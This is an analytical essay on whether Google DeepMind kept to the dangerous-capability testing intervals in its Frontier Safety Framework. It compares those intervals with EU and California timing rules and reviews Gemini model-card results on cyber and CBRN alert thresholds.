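*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, in the newsletter frontierrisk, describes the new version as an improvement overall that still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that holistic assessments work in a company with a strong safety culture that keeps to the spirit of its rules, but fail completely in one that only wants to appear safe. He thinks the leading laboratories' practical decisions have been reasonable so far, but complains that none of them will commit to anything.

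Another objection is technical. The lighter check relies heavily on general benchmarks, and a model can improve at one dangerous task without its scores on them changing much. Repeating the check doesn't necessarily help, because checks built on the same benchmarks will tend to miss the same things. If each check had a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous improvement, three in a row would all miss it less than 1 per cent of the time, but only if their errors were independent. A full assessment at a fixed interval limits how long such a miss can last. It would also catch gains from new tools and prompting methods that users discover after release, which involve no post-training run that would trigger a check. Version 3.1 relies on monitoring after release and the option of testing more often to catch those gains.

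Google could have kept a calendar limit alongside the event-based triggers and required a full assessment at whichever came first. That seems better than either system alone. Rerunning tests on an unchanged model takes fairly little effort, and the limit would matter most when the company believed nothing important had happened.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has since suggested a different way to address the reliance on internal judgement. Under his July 2026 proposal, described in Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*, laboratories would share models for outside review up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily. The proposal calls for updating the tests every quarter, not for re-testing each model that often. Outside review would help with the problem of companies judging their own launches, but a model kept inside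 the company would still have no deadline for re-testing.

### Timing rules in the EU and California

A fixed interval has partly returned through regulation. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act, and Google announced that month that it would sign. Under Measure 1.2 of the Code's safety and security chapter, a developer runs lighter evaluations at trigger points it defines itself, for instance by time, training compute or stage of development. The developer does a full risk assessment before putting a model on the EU market, and again when certain conditions in Measure 7.6 are met.

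Measure 7.6 requires a developer to update its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification for accepting the risks. For its most capable models on the market, the developer must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the six-monthly update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will follow within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model. Google therefore has a loose limit in Europe on the time between updates, which its own Framework lacks. The reports go to a regulator, not to the public.

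The Code probably influenced version 3.0, which appeared about seven weeks after the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Version 3.0 uses the same test as the Code, whether a justification has been "materially undermined", and in one place uses the Act's term "systemic risk". The Code can't explain why version 2.0 dropped the numbers, because it was still in draft at the time.

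California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Google meets the revenue threshold, and its largest models very probably meet the computing threshold. The law requires these developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year, but it sets no interval for testing models. They must also publish a report, including a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Each developer decides what counts as a substantial modification.

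SB 53 does apply to models used only by staff. Developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. This requirement covers only the reporting of assessments, so Google doesn't have to test an internal model each quarter to comply. The law also requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. If that rule had applied in February 2025, Google DeepMind would probably have had to explain why it dropped the two numbers.

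## Whether the schedule was followed

Google DeepMind tested its models for dangerous capabilities while version 1.0 was in force, but it has published too little about when it did so for the public to tell whether it kept to the sixfold and three-month figures.

### What a check would need

To check whether Google DeepMind followed the schedule, an outsider would need to know the date of each round of tests, the exact version of the model tested, and that version's effective compute relative to the last one tested. To check the three-month interval, they would also need to know when the company was fine-tuning the model, unless the pledge meant calendar months.

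Google has identified some of the model versions it tested. Its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives separate results for two versions, labelled 03-25 and 05-06 after their release dates. The card, a short account of how Google built and tested the model, gives no test dates and no figure for effective compute. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google ran its full set of tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks on "a similar earlier version" of the model, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

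Publication dates can narrow down when a test took place. Google had finished the 05-06 tests by 9 May 2025, the date on the card that reports them, which was three days after that version came out. But it may have tested the model weeks before releasing it, and for most rounds the range of possible dates is wider. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's index of the cards, gives the date of each card's latest update, which can be long after the release. Gemini 2.0 Flash first came out in December 2024, but its entry is dated 15 April 2025.

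### The period to be judged

The 3-month and sixfold intervals were in effect from 17 May 2024 to 4 February 2025, or 263 days. If "3 months" meant calendar months and the clock started on publication, Google DeepMind should have completed rounds of testing by mid-August and mid-November 2024. A third would have been due about two weeks after the company dropped the intervals. If effective compute grew between ninefold and thirtyfold a year, it rose about five- to twelvefold over the period, so the sixfold trigger would have applied once at most.

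The company could reply that none of this was due yet. It had aimed to implement the Framework only by early 2025, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* describes the company as "piloting" the document. If the schedule took effect on 1 January 2025, it lasted five weeks, so the company could hardly have broken the three-month part of the pledge or meaningfully kept it.

This defence is reasonable but not conclusive. Version 1.0 states in the present tense that frontier models "are tested periodically" for signs that they are approaching a CCL, and a Google DeepMind employee wrote within days that the company was running such tests anyway. So testing had begun, though neither statement implies that it was quarterly.

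To show that it kept the schedule, Google DeepMind would have to release a dated log of its test rounds, with a measure of effective compute for each. To show that it didn't, a critic would need evidence that the company had fine-tuned a frontier model for more than three months without testing it. Even that would show only that Google DeepMind had missed a target. A lack of published results isn't evidence of missed tests, because the company didn't promise in version 1.0 to publish any.

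### The releases and their test results

The table covers the main Gemini releases from the 1.5 generation onwards.

| Release | Dangerous-capability results | Version and timing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | In the Gemini 1.5 report, by May 2024 | Google later reported higher scores, without a test date |
| 2.0 Flash (experimental), December 2024 | Google said it had applied the Framework to "models such as Gemini 2.0" | Statement dated 4 February 2025 |
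| **4 February 2025: version 2.0 drops both numbers** | | |
| 2.0 Pro (experimental), February 2025 | As a comparison in the 2.5 Pro card | Tested by 9 May 2025 |
| 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | In its model card, by 9 May 2025 | Version 03-25 in all domains, 05-06 in cybersecurity only; "regular" interval of unstated length |
| 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | In the Gemini 2.5 report, by July 2025 | Versions up to 06-17; "regular cadence" |
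| 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Summarized in the Gemini 3 Pro report | Model card dated 1 August 2025 |
| 3 Pro, November 2025 | In its own Framework report, the same month | Full CBRN tests on an earlier version, limited ones on the final version |
| 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | In its model card | Card dated 19 February 2026 |
| 4 Argon, September 2026 | In a separate safety report | Report dated October 2026 |

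Only the first two rows are directly relevant to the pledge. Google had done this kind of testing before it made the pledge. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models, describes tests of hacking, persuasion and deception, and whether a model could acquire resources and improve itself. It also covers more than 360 questions on chemical hazards. Results for Gemini 1.5 Pro were public by the time Google DeepMind announced the Framework. The next model the company is known to have put through the process is Gemini 2.0.

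If Google tested Gemini 2.0 around its December release, about seven months had passed since the Gemini 1.5 results. A quarterly schedule would have required two rounds of testing in between.

The company tested 1.5 Pro at least once more. In a footnote to the 2.5 Pro card, Google wrote that 1.5 Pro's performance on its hacking challenges had "since increased significantly" from the published results, probably because of better post-training and scaffolding. The footnote doesn't date the test, which may have taken place in autumn 2024, when a round was due, or in spring 2025, to provide up-to-date figures for a chart. But the footnote does show that 1.5 Pro made the kind of gains the three-month trigger was meant to catch.

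Google also wrote in the May 2025 card that it did "not yet have dedicated evaluations" for one CCL in version 2.0. That CCL covers models that substantially accelerate AI development, for example to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. Version 1.0 had a similar CCL, so a year after the pledge Google still lacked a dedicated test for one of the dangers that regular testing was supposed to detect.

Google instead relied on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning tasks that each take a human practitioner several hours. It argued that a model that did so poorly on them was unlikely to speed up research much. This is a sensible stopgap for a weak model, but the card gives two very different figures for the model's performance. The text puts its average at roughly 10 to 30 per cent of human expert performance, while the results table gives a recalculated average of 0.73 on a scale normalised against a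 good human solution. If the second figure is the better guide, the argument is much weaker.

### Testing after the numbers were gone

Google's descriptions of its testing in 2025 suggest that it still had a regular interval, though it no longer published the length. The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card says that Google tests "at a regular cadence and on exceptional capability jumps" and mentions "the next regular testing interval". The interval could still have been three months, or as long as six.

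Google also weakened its claim about what the interval guaranteed. In the May card, it wrote that if a model stays below the alert threshold, "we can assume" that models developed before the next regular tests will not reach the CCL. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the whole model family, says only that such models are "unlikely" to reach it.

The 2.5 Pro tests did raise an alert. The model reached the threshold for the cyber uplift CCL, which describes a model that cuts the cost of high-impact cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more. Google announced a response plan that included more frequent testing, and its published results are consistent with that. On its set of 12 hard hacking challenges, the successive models solved the following:

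| Model version | Hard challenges solved |
|---|---|
| 2.5 Pro, 03-25 | 4 of 12 |
| 2.5 Pro, 05-06 | 4 of 12 |
| 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | 6 of 12 |
| 3 Pro, November 2025 | 11 of 12 |

The first three versions came out within three months of one another, so Google got cybersecurity results at least as often as a quarterly schedule would have required. For the May version, however, it repeated only some of the cybersecurity tests and relied on the March version's results in every other domain. The rise in June also calls for some caution, because a challenge counts as solved if the model succeeds once, and Google gave 2.5 Pro 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge in that run, compared with 10 to 30 for the other models in the comparison.

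Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best public example of the safety buffer working as intended. Google's tests triggered an alert while the model was still below the Critical Capability Level (CCL), and the company says neither later versions of 2.5 Pro nor Gemini 3 Pro reached that level.

The CBRN results are less reassuring. Google found that no version of 2.5 Pro up to 06-17 reached the CBRN alert threshold, and concluded that models developed before the next regular tests were unlikely to reach the CCL. Deep Think, a variant that reasons for longer before it answers, came out 45 days after the 06-17 version. It reached the alert threshold, and Google disclosed in November that it initially could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL. After further analysis, the company concluded that Deep Think had not.

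Google's forecast therefore held, but after half of a three-month testing interval, it was no longer certain that any of the buffer remained. A developer that waited for its next quarterly tests could have released Deep Think without knowing this. Google avoided that by assessing the new variant separately, which supports testing at releases as well as on a fixed schedule.

The CBRN alert was no longer active for Gemini 3 Pro. Google attributed this to its updated Framework, which it considered better calibrated to real-world harm. The CCL had originally described a model that could substantially increase a low-resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Google changed this to a model that could give low- to medium-resourced actors enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale". The new definition may well be better, but the change makes it harder for outsiders to judge how much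 warning the tests gave.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the cybersecurity alert threshold in February 2026, but not the CCL, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by a service that monitors changes in companies' terms and policies. In its summary of the Argon results, which Mowshowitz quotes, Google says it cannot rule out that the model, without safeguards, is approaching the CCLs for cyber uplift and for biological risks. Argon arrived eighteen months after 2.5 Pro first triggered the cybersecurity alert, so even allowing for the changed definitions, the alert came long before Google could no longer rule out that a model was approaching this CCL.

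Releases give an incomplete picture of what Google should have tested. Kavukcuoglu announced Argon on 30 September 2026, more than seven months after the 3.1 Pro card. In between, Google DeepMind lists cards for four models in its smaller Flash series, dated from May to September, any of which could have prompted a round of tests. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reports that the company had also planned a Gemini 3.5 Pro but moved on to Gemini 4 instead. An unreleased model needs no public model card, but the sixfold trigger in version 1.0 would still have covered it.

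### The missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

The one public dispute in this area was about publication. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics thought this broke commitments Google had made at a White House meeting in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that the card was "forthcoming".

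After the card appeared, Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, found it meagre. Google said it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that Google might stop releasing separate results for fine-tuned versions, which can behave quite differently from the original model. The May update partly addressed this concern by including new results for a revised version, but only for cybersecurity.

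Google's reply is evidence that it did not skip safety testing. It is weaker evidence that the company completed the dangerous-capability tests before launch, because Google runs several other kinds of safety test before a release, such as checks for harmful content. The card does not settle whether it did. In the card, Google wrote that its evaluations of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach any CCL, an inference that relies on the safety buffer.

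Google could therefore have launched Gemini 2.5 Pro based on the Gemini 2.0 results and finished the new tests afterwards. The public would then have been using a model that had crossed the cybersecurity alert threshold before anyone at Google knew it had. Alternatively, the tests may have been complete by launch, with only the paperwork late. Version 2.0 of the framework, which was in force by then, allowed both because it did not require testing to be finished before a release. The sixfold and three-month intervals had been dropped seven weeks earlier, so a late test in March 2025 could not have broken them either.

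### Outside assessments and Anthropic's disclosure

Outside reviewers have mostly graded what Google publishes. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared seven companies in *Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. It found a moderate level of detail in Google DeepMind's biological and chemical results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and a high level in Anthropic's for Claude 4 Opus. DeepSeek had published no such results. These grades help show how much readers can learn from a company's results, but a company could earn a high grade with a thorough report on tests it ran late.

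When Anthropic announced its revised policy in October 2024, it disclosed that it had completed one set of its own evaluations three days late. It also acknowledged that standard techniques might have drawn slightly better performance from its models in some tests, and it judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk. A three-day delay is trivial for safety, but the disclosure is informative because Anthropic must have had a definite due date and checked itself against it.

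Google DeepMind's frontier safety page lists the four versions of the Framework and links to the Gemini 3 Pro safety report, but does not show which test rounds the company completed on time. The company could publish this for version 1.0 without revealing anything sensitive about its models. The date of each round between May 2024 and February 2025, with the name of the model tested, would be enough to check the three-month figure. Checking the sixfold figure would require one more number per round, the ratio of the model's effective compute to that of the previous model tested. Google could round this ratio heavily to protect commercial secrets.
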